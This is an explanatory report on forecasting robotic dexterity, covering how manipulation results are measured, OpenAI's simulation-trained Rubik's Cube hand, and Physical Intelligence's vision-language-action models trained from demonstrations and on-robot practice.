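# Forecasting robotic dexterity and what it means for AI acting in the physical world

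## What robotic dexterity is and how it is measured

Robotic dexterity is the ability of a robot to grasp, move and use objects with controlled contact and force. Seating an electrical connector or buttoning a shirt takes far more dexterity than lifting a box off a shelf. General dexterity is the ability to do most manual tasks an ordinary adult can do, in places the robot has not seen, without engineers preparing each task for it. People tend to have this in mind when they ask when robots will do housework or plumbing. No robot has general dexterity as of late 2026. When robots might achieve it matters beyond robotics because AI systems still depend on people for nearly all manual work, including the work that keeps their own computers running.

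Researchers often define the term more narrowly. Abuelsamen's survey of 113 learning methods for robot hands, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), calls a hand dexterous only if it can change an object's position or orientation without putting the object down. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) ties dexterous manipulation to robots with multi-fingered or human-like hands. Both definitions would exclude a two-fingered gripper that folds towels. The wider definition is more useful for forecasting because what matters is which jobs a robot can do, not the shape of its hand or gripper.

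Dexterity is distinct from locomotion, the ability to walk, run and keep balance. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The winning time a year earlier was 21.5 seconds. At the same games, robots had trouble driving nails into a board, even when a team member wearing gloves controlled every movement. Nature Portfolio's *博尔特也拦不住这届机器人，但它们还不会钉钉子* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* report, gives these results along with an explanation from the Stanford computer scientist Karen Liu. She says that a sprint or a backflip follows a set trajectory, so the controller can have the right torque ready for every millisecond, whereas a hand touches a tool over only a small area, which makes it hard to apply force. A humanoid also beat the human half-marathon record in Beijing that April,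 finishing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, but Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) points out that it had a premapped course and a crew of handlers.

Dexterity also differs from precision. Car factories often use 400 to 1,000 industrial robots each, according to *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Those robots repeat a programmed motion very quickly and accurately inside a fenced cell where every part arrives in the same place. If a part is moved a few centimetres, the welding arm will miss it. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that preparing the cells for a new welding line in an existing car plant costs roughly four to six times as much as the robots.

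In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec described the general pattern, now called Moravec's paradox. He wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform at an adult level on an intelligence test or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. The usual explanation is that evolution spent millions of years on seeing and moving and very little time on abstract reasoning, so the older skills feel effortless to people despite their complexity. In his later essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalled that reasoning programs in the early 1970s performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best programs for controlling a robot arm needed hours to locate and lift a few blocks. Mobility was one of his two examples, but since the Beijing races the paradox has described hands better than legs.

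### What one shirt demands

*Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Benjie Holson's list of challenges for household robots, includes hanging up a man's dress shirt that starts unbuttoned, with one sleeve inside out. The shirt must end up on the hanger with the sleeve turned right side out and at least one button fastened.

The robot has to find the collar in a heap of cloth and work out that the missing sleeve is inside the body of the shirt. A wooden block rests on one of six sides, as Holson notes, but cloth can bunch up in countless ways, so the robot will never have encountered this exact heap before. Once a hand goes into the sleeve, its fingertips are out of the camera's view.

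Inside the sleeve, the fingers must pinch the cuff and draw it back while the other hand holds the shoulder. The fingers also have to fit. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* reports that Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that took up Holson's list, had a gripper too wide for shirt sleeves. Abuelsamen explains that contact is also hard to model mathematically, because a finger can push on an object but cannot pull it, and a different set of equations describes the motion each time a fingertip lands or lifts off. In this task, fingertips make and break contact repeatedly.

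A robot buttoning a shirt has to keep its force within a range that is hard to judge from camera images. The cuff slips if the robot pinches too weakly, and the whole shirt comes out of its other hand if it pulls too hard. It also has to push the button through a narrow hole while other fingers hold the cloth taut.

If the cuff slips halfway, a programmed arm would finish its motions holding nothing. A dexterous robot must detect the slip, find the sleeve, and continue from a position nobody planned for. Wai-keung Fung, in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), judges that no robot can yet reliably do the whole laundry process. Holson's follow-up, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, still listed the shirt prize as unclaimed.

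### Hands, sensors and policies

Many robot arms end in a gripper, usually two jaws that open and close. *The Developments and Challenges towards Dexterous and Embodied Robotic Manipulation* (2025) found that research still concentrated on two-fingered grippers. These can hold almost anything, but they generally have to set a screwdriver down and pick it up again to turn it around. A multi-fingered hand can turn the screwdriver within its grasp, but it has many more joints to control.

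A robot hand or arm's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. The figures on product pages may not be comparable, because Abuelsamen found that makers use the term for three different quantities: joints, joints with their own drive, and motors. The Shadow Hand, a common research hand, has 24 joints, of which 20 have their own drive. The Pisa/IIT SoftHand moves 19 joints with a single motor, and its designers did not intend it to manipulate objects within the hand.

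A robot's sensors usually include cameras and encoders, which report the angle of each joint. Some robots also have force sensors at the wrist, or tactile sensors, which measure pressure, slip, vibration or shape at the surface of the hand. Tactile sensing is still rare. The robot acted on readings from a touch sensor physically on its hand in only eight of Abuelsamen's 113 methods.

The policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record people doing the task and fit the policy to reproduce the recordings. The recordings often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot at a distance through gloves, a headset or a matching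 arm. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives a reward when they work. This takes so many attempts that developers mostly run it in a simulator and then move the policy to a real robot. That step, called sim-to-real transfer, can fail wherever the simulated physics differs from real physics. In Abuelsamen's sample, simulator-trained methods outnumbered those trained on human demonstrations by 13 papers to 4 in 2023, but by 2025 demonstrations accounted for 22 of 34 papers.

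### How to read a result

Readers can mostly judge a robot result by four measures: success rate, speed compared with a human, variety of tasks and places, and how often people intervene.

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task as the testers defined it in advance. It depends heavily on that definition. In one grasping paper in Abuelsamen's survey, the hand must hold the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds; in another, half a second in simulation is enough. The rate also depends on how many tries the robot gets. *HyperSim* (2026) reports success on the first attempt separately from success within three. A robot with an independent 60% chance on each attempt would score 60% on the first measure and 94% on the second, because 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936.

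The number of trials matters just as much, and only 70 of the 113 papers state it. Among papers that give a count for each condition, the commonest is ten. For *s* successes in *n* trials, with p̂ = *s*/*n*, a standard range for the true success rate (the Wilson interval) runs between

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Eight successes in ten trials give a range from 49% to 94%, which covers both a coin toss and something close to a product. Abuelsamen calculates that pinning a rate down to ten points either way takes about 100 trials. Comparisons are more expensive still: *Physical AI* (2026) puts the cost of telling a 60% policy from a 70% one at about 356 trials for each.

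Few laboratories run anywhere near that many. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) came closer, with nearly 2,700 runs on real robots and a second check of the scoring on about 27% of them. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) cut the testing needed to compare policies by up to 70% against standard methods, by scoring partial progress instead of pass or fail and stopping once there was enough evidence.

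Speed against a human is the robot's time compared with a person's for the same job. Holson allows entrants ten times as long as he took. A robot at that pace could be useful for folding laundry overnight but not for staffing a packing line, even if its success rate were the same at both.

Variety covers how many tasks, objects and places a test included, and whether they appeared in the robot's training. Forty of Abuelsamen's 113 papers report tests on unfamiliar objects, and half of those used ten objects or fewer. Success rates can fall sharply in unfamiliar conditions. On Bench2Dex, a benchmark for two-handed tasks, the best policy succeeded in about half its runs under conditions that matched its training, and in about a fifth when several conditions changed at once.

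An intervention is any human help, remote or on site, during a task counted as autonomous. A person controlled the winning hand live in the cable-connection and bottle-opening events at the 2026 Beijing games, according to glove maker MANUS's *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games*, so those medals are evidence about the hand and the operator, not about a policy. People can also help outside the scored attempt. In ordinary laboratory tests, according to *AutoEval* (2025), a person supervises throughout and resets the scene between trials. Such help costs a business money. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that early warehouse picking robots needed a person for about 40% of their failed picks, with an average recovery time of about six minutes.

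A video of one success leaves out nearly all of this. The viewer cannot tell how many takes failed or how the robot performs in other rooms, and may not see the operator. Even an honest video of the only attempt would be weak evidence of reliability. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *pⁿ*, and the conventional 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which *pⁿ* equals 0.025. Twenty successes in twenty attempts give a lower bound of 83.2%, while one success in one attempt gives 2.5%. A genuine video can show that the hardware is capable of the task, which sometimes was not known before.

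### Proposed yardsticks

Results from different laboratories will be hard to compare until the laboratories run the same tests. They do not yet agree on what "grasp" or "success" means, according to Six Degrees of Robotics' *Robot Dexterity Has a Benchmarking Problem*. The article describes efforts by COMPARE, a community backed by the US National Science Foundation, to settle definitions and test methods before anyone writes a formal standard. Touch data are especially hard to compare because sensors from different makers record different physical quantities in different formats.

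One concrete proposal is POMDAR, a set of 18 tasks on 3D-printed apparatus, which Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, drew from catalogues of human hand movements. Twelve tasks involve manipulating an object within the hand and six involve grasping. The score for each is

$$\text{Score} = 0.8 \times \text{Correctness} + 0.2 \times \text{Speed}$$

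where correctness runs from 0 to 1 and speed is the average human time divided by the robot's. A hand that completes a task perfectly but takes five times as long as a person therefore scores 0.84, against 1 for the average person. The weighting is deliberate, since reliable completion is still the hard part, but it makes a high score compatible with a very slow robot.

Liconti and colleagues ran the test on four versions of one hand, with between 5 and 16 degrees of freedom unlocked. Adding a third finger improved grasping a lot. Going from three fingers to five, without letting them spread sideways, added little, and on some tasks, such as scissors, all the versions did about equally well. These results are a good reason to distrust joint counts as a measure of dexterity. However, a person controlled the hand throughout, so the scores also reflect the gloves and the operator's skill.

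DexBench is a benchmark based on paid work. In *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation*, which the World Economic Forum published ahead of its June 2026 meeting in China, Ryu, Ahn and Cho call for the whole industry to adopt it. DexBench would classify each job by how hard the object is to perceive and control, from rigid parts to materials that deform, and by which of five skills the job demands: finding a grip that holds, placing contact accurately, acting at the right instant, sensing force, and recovering when a first try fails. Folding clothes requires all five. They say that 18 basic tasks, combined into roughly 80 cases, cover most manipulation in manufacturing, logistics and service work. If that is right, a buyer could test a robot on the tasks a particular production line requires. However, they give no data for the claim, and all three work for RLWRLD, a robotics company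 promoting the benchmark.

SemiAnalysis's levels of autonomy measure more than dexterity. They track what robots can do well enough to earn money. Level 0 is scripted motion. Level 1 robots pick varied items out of bins, Level 2 robots find their way through open surroundings, and Level 3 robots do low-skill manipulation such as folding towels. Level 4 covers tasks that depend on force, like finding a phone in a pocket or starting a screw on its thread. In July 2025, Knuhtsen and colleagues placed Level 3 in early pilots and Level 4 in research. They describe the levels along two axes, dexterity and agency (planning and acting in an open world). The levels combine both axes in one scale, so a higher level doesn't always require more dexterity. A robot could move from Level 1 to Level 2 by gaining agency, even if it had no hands.

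### Two senses of physical autonomy

An AI system has physical autonomy when it can bring about physical effects without a human deciding or approving each step. Self-sufficiency requires much more, because AI systems would have to keep their own hardware, power and supply chains running without human labour. In everyday use, "autonomous" can mean either.

Robots in "dark factories", which run without workers or lights, can operate with little human involvement and very little dexterity. A representative of the robot maker FANUC told Knuhtsen and colleagues about one in Japan where robots build a new robot every 80 seconds. The machines follow fixed programs, and nobody approves their individual movements. They also schedule their own downtime so that a person can come in and make repairs. A robot replacing that person would need to loosen a seized bolt or reseat a cable by feel, inside a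 machine that may have broken in a new way.

An AI system may need much less dexterity to act on the physical world than to be self-sufficient in it. It can open a valve through a control network without having hands. To be self-sufficient, it would also have to keep power stations, mines and chip factories running, which might take something close to general dexterity unless engineers redesigned the equipment so that simpler machines could service it.

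## OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand and training in simulation

In May 2017 OpenAI set out to train a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, with all of the training in a simulator. By July 2017 a simulated hand could do it. A year later the real hand could only turn a plain block, and OpenAI did not announce a solve with it until October 2019. The project is a useful case for forecasting because success on hardware came more than two years after success in simulation. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's blog post about the result, *Solving Rubik's Cube*.

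### Turning a block

OpenAI used the Shadow Hand, which had been on sale since 2005, and put it in a cage with three colour cameras and 16 motion-capture cameras that followed markers on the fingertips. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the first experiment, in which the hand had to turn a block in its palm to match a target orientation. Once the block matched, the hand received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

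To get enough attempts for reinforcement learning, Andrychowicz and colleagues ran the simulator on 384 machines, which produced about two years of simulated experience every hour. They moved the result to the real hand in five steps:

1. They built a model of the hand and the block in a physics simulator and adjusted it to match measurements from the real hand.
2. At the start of every simulated episode, they drew new physical settings at random. Friction varied from 0.7 to 1.3 times its measured value and masses from 0.5 to 1.5 times. They also added delays, noise and small random pushes on the block.
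3. They trained the policy on these varied simulations. It earned reward for bringing the block closer to the target, a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for a drop.
4. They trained a separate network to find the block in camera images, using only rendered pictures with random colours, lighting and camera positions.
5. They ran both networks on the real robot without any further training.

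The second step is domain randomization. It changes what the training maximizes. Instead of the reward in one simulated world, the policy maximizes the expected reward averaged over many:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim P_\phi}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi_\theta,\,e_\lambda)}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

Here π with weights θ is the policy, and λ is a list of simulator settings such as friction, mass and delay. *P* is the distribution they are drawn from, *e* is the simulator running with them, and τ is one episode. The reward at each moment is *r*, and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. A policy that works at only one value of friction scores poorly on average. Researchers hope the real world will behave like one more draw from the distribution.

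A policy can raise this average by finding motions that work under nearly all settings, or by working out the settings as it goes. The block policy seems to have partly worked out the settings. After it had handled a block for five seconds, its memory could be used to correctly predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average 80% of the time. On the real hand, the policy with a memory reached a median of 13 targets, compared with 3.5 for policies without one.

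That median of 13 came from ten trials. In simulation, the same policy had a median of 50, the maximum. Without any randomization, the median on the real hand was 0, so the method clearly mattered, but it raised the simulated experience needed to learn the task from about three years in a single fixed world to about 100 years with everything randomized. The hand also did worse with other objects. After extra training on an eight-sided prism, it managed a median of five targets, and it never got beyond a few turns with a ball. Even so, the MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling said in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* that she was "kind of amazed" that it had worked.

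### Automatic domain randomization

Engineers had chosen the ranges manually, and this approach turned out to be fragile. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) reran the 2018 block policy after modifying the hand and its cage, and the policy's median fell from 13 to 2. They then trained a new policy on their improved simulator with the old ranges. It reached a median of 50 in simulation but 1 on the robot.

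Their solution, automatic domain randomization (ADR), lets the policy's own performance set the ranges. Each setting has a lower and an upper edge, and the simulator draws values uniformly between them. At the start, both edges sit at the measured value, so there is only one simulated world. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Pick one setting at random and fix it at its lower or upper edge. Draw all the other settings from their current ranges.
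2. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches in the episode.
3. Once that edge has 240 results, average them and clear the record.
4. If the average is 20 or more, move the edge outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move the edge inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it alone.

About half of the runs test an edge in this way. The others draw every setting from its range and serve only as training.

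The size of the cube shows how this works in numbers. The simulator computes the width *x* from a setting λ by

$$x = x_0\,e^{0.15\lambda}$$

where *x*₀ is 57 mm, the normal width, and λ starts at 0. Suppose the upper edge has reached 0.50, which gives a cube 61.4 mm wide. The policy plays 240 episodes with a cube of exactly that width. If it averages 23 goals, the edge moves to 0.52, or 61.6 mm. An average of 15 leaves it where it is, and an average of 8 moves it back to 0.48, or 61.3 mm. By the end of training the range ran from 49 to 66 mm. Getting there took about 50 net steps in each direction, which means at least 12,000 edge tests on each side for this one setting.

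Some of the final ranges were much wider than any real variation. Simulated gravity ran from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, though gravity in the laboratory does not change. Akkaya and colleagues hypothesized that a network cannot memorize a separate solution for each of so many simulated worlds, so it has to learn to adapt during the attempt. When they tested this over 10,000 simulated trials, the policy took about 5.6 seconds for the first flip of the cube and about 4 seconds for later flips. When they wiped its memory partway through, the flips slowed down and then sped up again.

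On the old block task, the best ADR policy raised the real median from 13 to 42.

### Two full solves in ten

Training for the cube ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and added up to roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. The hand could either turn the top face by a quarter turn or flip the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The test used one scramble of 43 moves, made up of 26 turns and 17 flips. Akkaya and colleagues started each trial with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, because this is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. They ran ten trials for each policy.

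| Training | How the system tracked the faces | Average moves completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, several months | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

With ten trials, the 20% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 6% to 51%, and the 60% anywhere from 31% to 83%. Some scores were also close to the cut-offs. One trial ended at 42 moves, one short of a full scramble, and two of the six that reached the halfway mark got no further. On average the best policy took 6.6 seconds for a flip and 11.8 seconds for a turn, so a full solve would take about seven minutes.

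OpenAI's blog post led with the 60% figure and described the 26-turn scramble as maximally difficult. That description has a basis, since no position needs more than 26 quarter turns, but the scramble was a random draw from the program that produces ordinary competition scrambles. For a thoroughly mixed cube, 20% is probably the better estimate of the robot's success rate.

### The argument over "solving"

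Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called the announcement misleading. His main complaint, according to Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, was that the hand had not learned to solve the puzzle. A standard program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out the moves, and the neural network only carried them out. Other critics pointed to the sensors in the cube and to the hand's failure in eight in ten attempts. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the criticism was in bad faith, and Greg Brockman, its chairman, called it unjustified.

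Marcus had a fair point about the word "solving", but OpenAI had disclosed that it used Kociemba's algorithm, and his complaint has little to do with dexterity. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* argued that a hand that doesn't drop things is harder to build than a program that solves the puzzle.

The objection about sensors is more serious. Akkaya and colleagues had rebuilt a commercial "smart" cube so that it reported the angle of each face by Bluetooth to within about 5 degrees. When they relied on cameras instead, the hand completed no full scrambles in ten trials. Even with cameras, they had to remove a corner from each centre sticker to show which way a face had turned. The objects a robot picks up in a kitchen will not have such sensors or markings.

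The skill also covered only one object. The policy could not open a jar or pick up a pen. It did keep turning the cube when the hand wore a rubber glove, when some of the fingers were tied together, and when someone poked the cube with a plush giraffe. None of these conditions were part of its training, but nobody measured how often it succeeded under them. The result was strong evidence that a policy can learn difficult finger movements in simulation and use them on real hardware. It was much weaker evidence of general dexterity, because each new object could have required a new model and another long training run.

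### Why OpenAI closed the team

OpenAI shut down its robotics work in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, explained the decision in a 2021 podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?*. The team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning on data it generated itself. Meanwhile, language models were improving quickly by first learning to predict huge amounts of existing text. Zaremba thought such pre-training provided "100X cheaper IQ points", and robotics had no comparable data. He still believed in the team's approach and said a company devoted to robotics would probably have continued.

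He thought that someone might find a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or that video models might become as powerful as text models. He expected such video models to need far more computing power, and he worried that models of that size would be too slow to control a robot in real time. The closure is therefore better evidence of where OpenAI expected the fastest progress than of a limit on what simulation could do. It shows that a leading laboratory with a record-setting hand did not expect more simulated practice alone to be the quickest way to general-purpose AI.

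### Why feet came before fingers

OpenAI's engineers ran into many of the problems that make contact hard to simulate. Their simulator treated the fingertips and block as perfectly rigid, though real fingertips give when they press on something. It also applied force directly to the joints instead of pulling on tendons as the real hand does. On the real hand, an edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole that the model left out. The Rubik's Cube was even harder to simulate because its 26 pieces rub against one another, it flexes slightly, and a face that is a little out of line can lock its neighbours. The team did not use the touch sensors in the hand's fingertips because the readings changed with temperature and air pressure as well as force, and the team had no good way to simulate that.

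Walking transferred to real robots earlier, and Andrychowicz and colleagues already cited an example in 2018. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), training in simulation has since led to widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots, while manipulating objects within the hand remains difficult. This is probably because a walking robot mainly needs a good model of its own body, which its makers can measure, and of the contact between a few feet and ground that stays still. A hand has to control an object whose weight, shape and friction may be unfamiliar, and which moves whenever a finger touches it. The hand may also drop the object if a finger slips, while a walking robot can often recover from a slip with its next step.

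Walking on two legs also looked hard at the time. In the 2021 interview, Zaremba said that people had made simulated humanoids walk for years and that "none of it works in reality". Five years later, a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record. A forecast based on the failures of 2021 would have been badly wrong about legs, which is some reason for caution about forecasting progress with hands the same way.

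The newer work tries to simulate more of what OpenAI left out. *Closing the Reality Gap* combines a fast simulation of touch, a way to infer the force at each joint from the motor's current, and random variation in how the motors respond. Softer hardware may also help. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) tested a flexible, tendon-driven arm that grasps by bending its whole body around an object. It succeeded in 73 of 100 simulated attempts and 16 of 21 real ones, with no visible gap between simulation and reality. One proposed reason is that a flexible body absorbs small errors, which stiff fingers do less well.

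### Benchmarks that stay in the simulator

Some tests of dexterity run entirely in simulation, so they can be repeated far more often than OpenAI's ten trials could. *DexJoCo* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 11 tasks for a simulated arm with a 16-joint hand, including hammering a nail, folding glasses and using tongs. People wearing motion-capture gloves recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. Policies are each tested in 1,650 episodes under each set of conditions.

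Small visual changes caused large drops in success rates. π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, hammered the nail in 84.7% of episodes when only the positions of objects varied. When the camera angle, lighting and table texture varied too, it succeeded in 17.3%, although its training data had varied in the same way. No policy did better than 57.3% with the tongs, even under the easier conditions. *Beyond Actions* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reported an overall score of 50.97%, about 12 points above π0.5's.

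The benchmark is not yet standardized. *Hi3R-VLA* (2026) leaves out a task in which two hands unlock an iPad, because 42 of its 100 demonstrations fail when the simulator replays them. An average over the remaining 10 tasks is not comparable with one over all 11. *DexJoCo-X* (2026) extends the idea to seven hands on six tasks, so that developers can check whether a method depends on one hand design. None of these scores measures whether a policy would work on a real hand. A low score is still informative, because a policy that fails half the time in a simulator would also have to cope with real friction on a physical hand.

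### Real hands since 2022

Researchers have since managed without some of the special conditions that OpenAI's hand needed. In *Visual Dexterity*, Chen, Tippur and colleagues (2022) trained a controller in simulation, and it turned objects it had never encountered, using one ordinary depth camera instead of a cage full of equipment. The median turn took about seven seconds, and the hand could turn objects while facing downward, when it also had to keep them from falling.

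Policies now lose less performance when they move from simulation to a real robot, but the loss is still larger for manipulation within the hand. *DexSim2Real* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to help choose how to randomize the simulation. Its policy picked up and placed objects successfully 96.8% of the time in simulation and 92.3% on the robot. For turning an object within the hand, its success rate fell from 81.4% to 71.2%. Policies trained with ADR fell from 94.1% to 78.2% on the first task and from 63.8% to 42.5% on the second. If those results hold up elsewhere, newer methods have roughly halved the loss on in-hand turning compared with OpenAI's ADR, from 21 points to 10.

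Other recent results are less encouraging. *DexFormer 2.0* (November 2026) tested a grasping policy on a combination of arm and hand that the main simulated training had left out. The policy got the object into a basket in 17 of 25 trials, or 68%, with a 95% range of 48% to 83%. It controlled only the grasp, and a fixed script lifted and carried the object. The simulated tests used different objects and a different definition of success, so the paper gives no figure for the gap between simulated and real performance.

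An average can also hide how much success varies between tasks. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) tested plain reinforcement learning, with control of the fingers only, as a comparison on seven real tasks. This baseline succeeded in 16 of 35 trials. It succeeded in all 15 trials of three tasks, involving a tray, a tissue box and a book, but in only one of 20 trials on the other four. The paper's own method, which starts from a video of a person doing the task, averaged 95.7% across all seven.

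*DEXTERA* (2026) gives the clearest sign of what simulation still lacks. It used only simulated data to train three kinds of policy for hands on real arms, and tested each on six combinations of task and robot. Their success rates averaged 62.4% in simulation but were 35.0%, 15.8% and 36.7% on real robots. Poor simulated motions were probably not the main cause, because robots that replayed prepared motions succeeded in 343 of 390 real trials. Success fell much more when the policies had to choose movements from camera images. Adding a limited number of real-robot demonstrations raised the three rates to 62.5%, 55.8% and 67.5%.

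## Physical Intelligence's models and learning from demonstrations

Wojciech Zaremba said OpenAI closed its robotics team mainly because robots had nothing like the huge stock of text that language models learn from. Physical Intelligence is trying to build such a stock from recordings of robots at work. Its founders include the robot-learning researchers Karol Hausman, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, and it introduced its first general model, π0, in October 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). The company trained π0 on images and text from the internet, public collections of robot recordings, and its own recordings of dexterous tasks on eight different robots.

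Later versions kept the basic design. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025) was designed to help robots work in unfamiliar homes. π\*0.6, from November 2025, added training through practice on the robot itself, and π0.7, from April 2026, does many tasks without separate training for each. The robots in the π\*0.6 and π0.7 tests all had two-jaw grippers.

### From camera images to joint movements

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model with about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe two main parts. The backbone is a 4-billion-parameter network, Gemma 3, that Google had already trained on images and text. The action expert is a smaller network of 860 million parameters that produces the movements. The model runs in a loop:

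1. Up to four cameras supply the current view and a few earlier frames. The model also receives the positions of the robot's joints, an instruction such as "peel vegetables" and usually a smaller step such as "pick up the peeler".
2. The backbone encodes all of this as lists of numbers.
3. The action expert reads those numbers and produces an action chunk, a sequence of 50 commands for the joints and grippers. On most of the company's robots this covers one second.
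4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and then switches to a new chunk based on fresh images.

Producing a chunk takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. The robot can't freeze while it waits, so Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training.

The simplest way to train the action expert would be to have it predict the recorded movement directly. This fails when people do the same thing in different ways. If half of the operators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements goes straight through the cup. Flow matching avoids the problem by training the network to turn random noise into one plausible movement. In the notation of Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, a similar model from a Chinese humanoid-robot company, the loss is essentially

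$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,\tau,c)-(A-\epsilon)\right\rVert^2\right],\qquad A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

Here *A* is a recorded action chunk, written as a list of numbers, and ε is random noise of the same length. The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the mixture *A*^τ, which is pure noise at 0 and the recorded movement at 1. The context *c* is the model's full input (images, instruction and joint positions). The function *v* is the action expert, with weights θ. It must predict *A* − ε, the full change from the noise to the recorded movement. The squared double bars sum the squared errors, and 𝔼 is the average over recordings, noise and values of τ.

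Suppose the recorded angle for one joint is 10 degrees, the noise is −6 and τ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−6) = −2 degrees, and the right answer is 10 − (−6) = 16. Adding the remaining three-quarters of 16 to −2 gives 10, the recorded angle.

When the robot is operating, π0.7 has no recording to aim for, so it starts from pure noise. It predicts a change, adds a fifth of it, and predicts again from the result, finishing the chunk of actions after five steps. Depending on the starting noise, the movement may go to the left or right of the cup.

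### Why imitation drifts

A policy trained only on good demonstrations learns what to do in the situations skilled operators get into, but its own small mistakes lead it into different ones. If the gripper picks up a sleeve two centimetres from the usual place, the cloth hangs in a way that few recordings show, so the next movement is likely to be worse, and the one after that worse still.

Small errors can add up quickly over a long task. Suppose a robot works for 200 seconds and makes two decisions a second, each with a one in 1,000 chance of taking it somewhere unfamiliar. If it always recovered at once, it would make 0.4 bad decisions per attempt on average. If it never recovered, it would complete the task without trouble only 67% of the time (0.999⁴⁰⁰) and would spend an average of about 70 of its 400 decisions lost. For a small error rate *e* and *T* decisions, the number spent lost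 is roughly *eT*²/2, so doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples it. Real robots fall between these two cases, since they can recover from some mistakes.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π\*0.6* that a policy that copies people can at best match the demonstrations, and those come from operators controlling a robot remotely, which is slower and clumsier than using their own hands.

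### Practice on the job

Amin and colleagues dealt with both problems by training on the robot's own attempts. Their method, Recap, works as follows:

1. They train a second network, the value function, to look at the camera images and estimate how many steps remain until the task succeeds.
2. They train the policy on demonstrations of one task and let the robot try it. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
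3. They update the value function with the new attempts and use it to score every action the robot took.
4. They retrain the policy on everything, including the failures, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" attached to each action. An operator's corrections always count as positive.
5. When the robot goes to work, they give the policy the "positive" label, so that it produces the better kind of action.

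The score in the third step is called the advantage:

$$\text{Advantage}_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

The reward *r* is −1 for each step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails. *V* is the value function's estimate from the observation *o*, so on a successful attempt it is minus the number of steps left. Suppose the robot is an estimated 1,000 steps from a folded shirt, and 50 steps later the estimate is 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot made progress faster than expected. If the second estimate were 980, the advantage would be −30. An action counts as positive if its advantage is above a threshold set for each task.

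This gives the policy examples of the awkward positions its mistakes lead to and of what worked there. The policy can also become faster than its teachers, because quick actions score better than slow ones. Operators' corrections alone would probably not have been enough. Amin and colleagues note that taking over mid-task is disruptive and does little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed.

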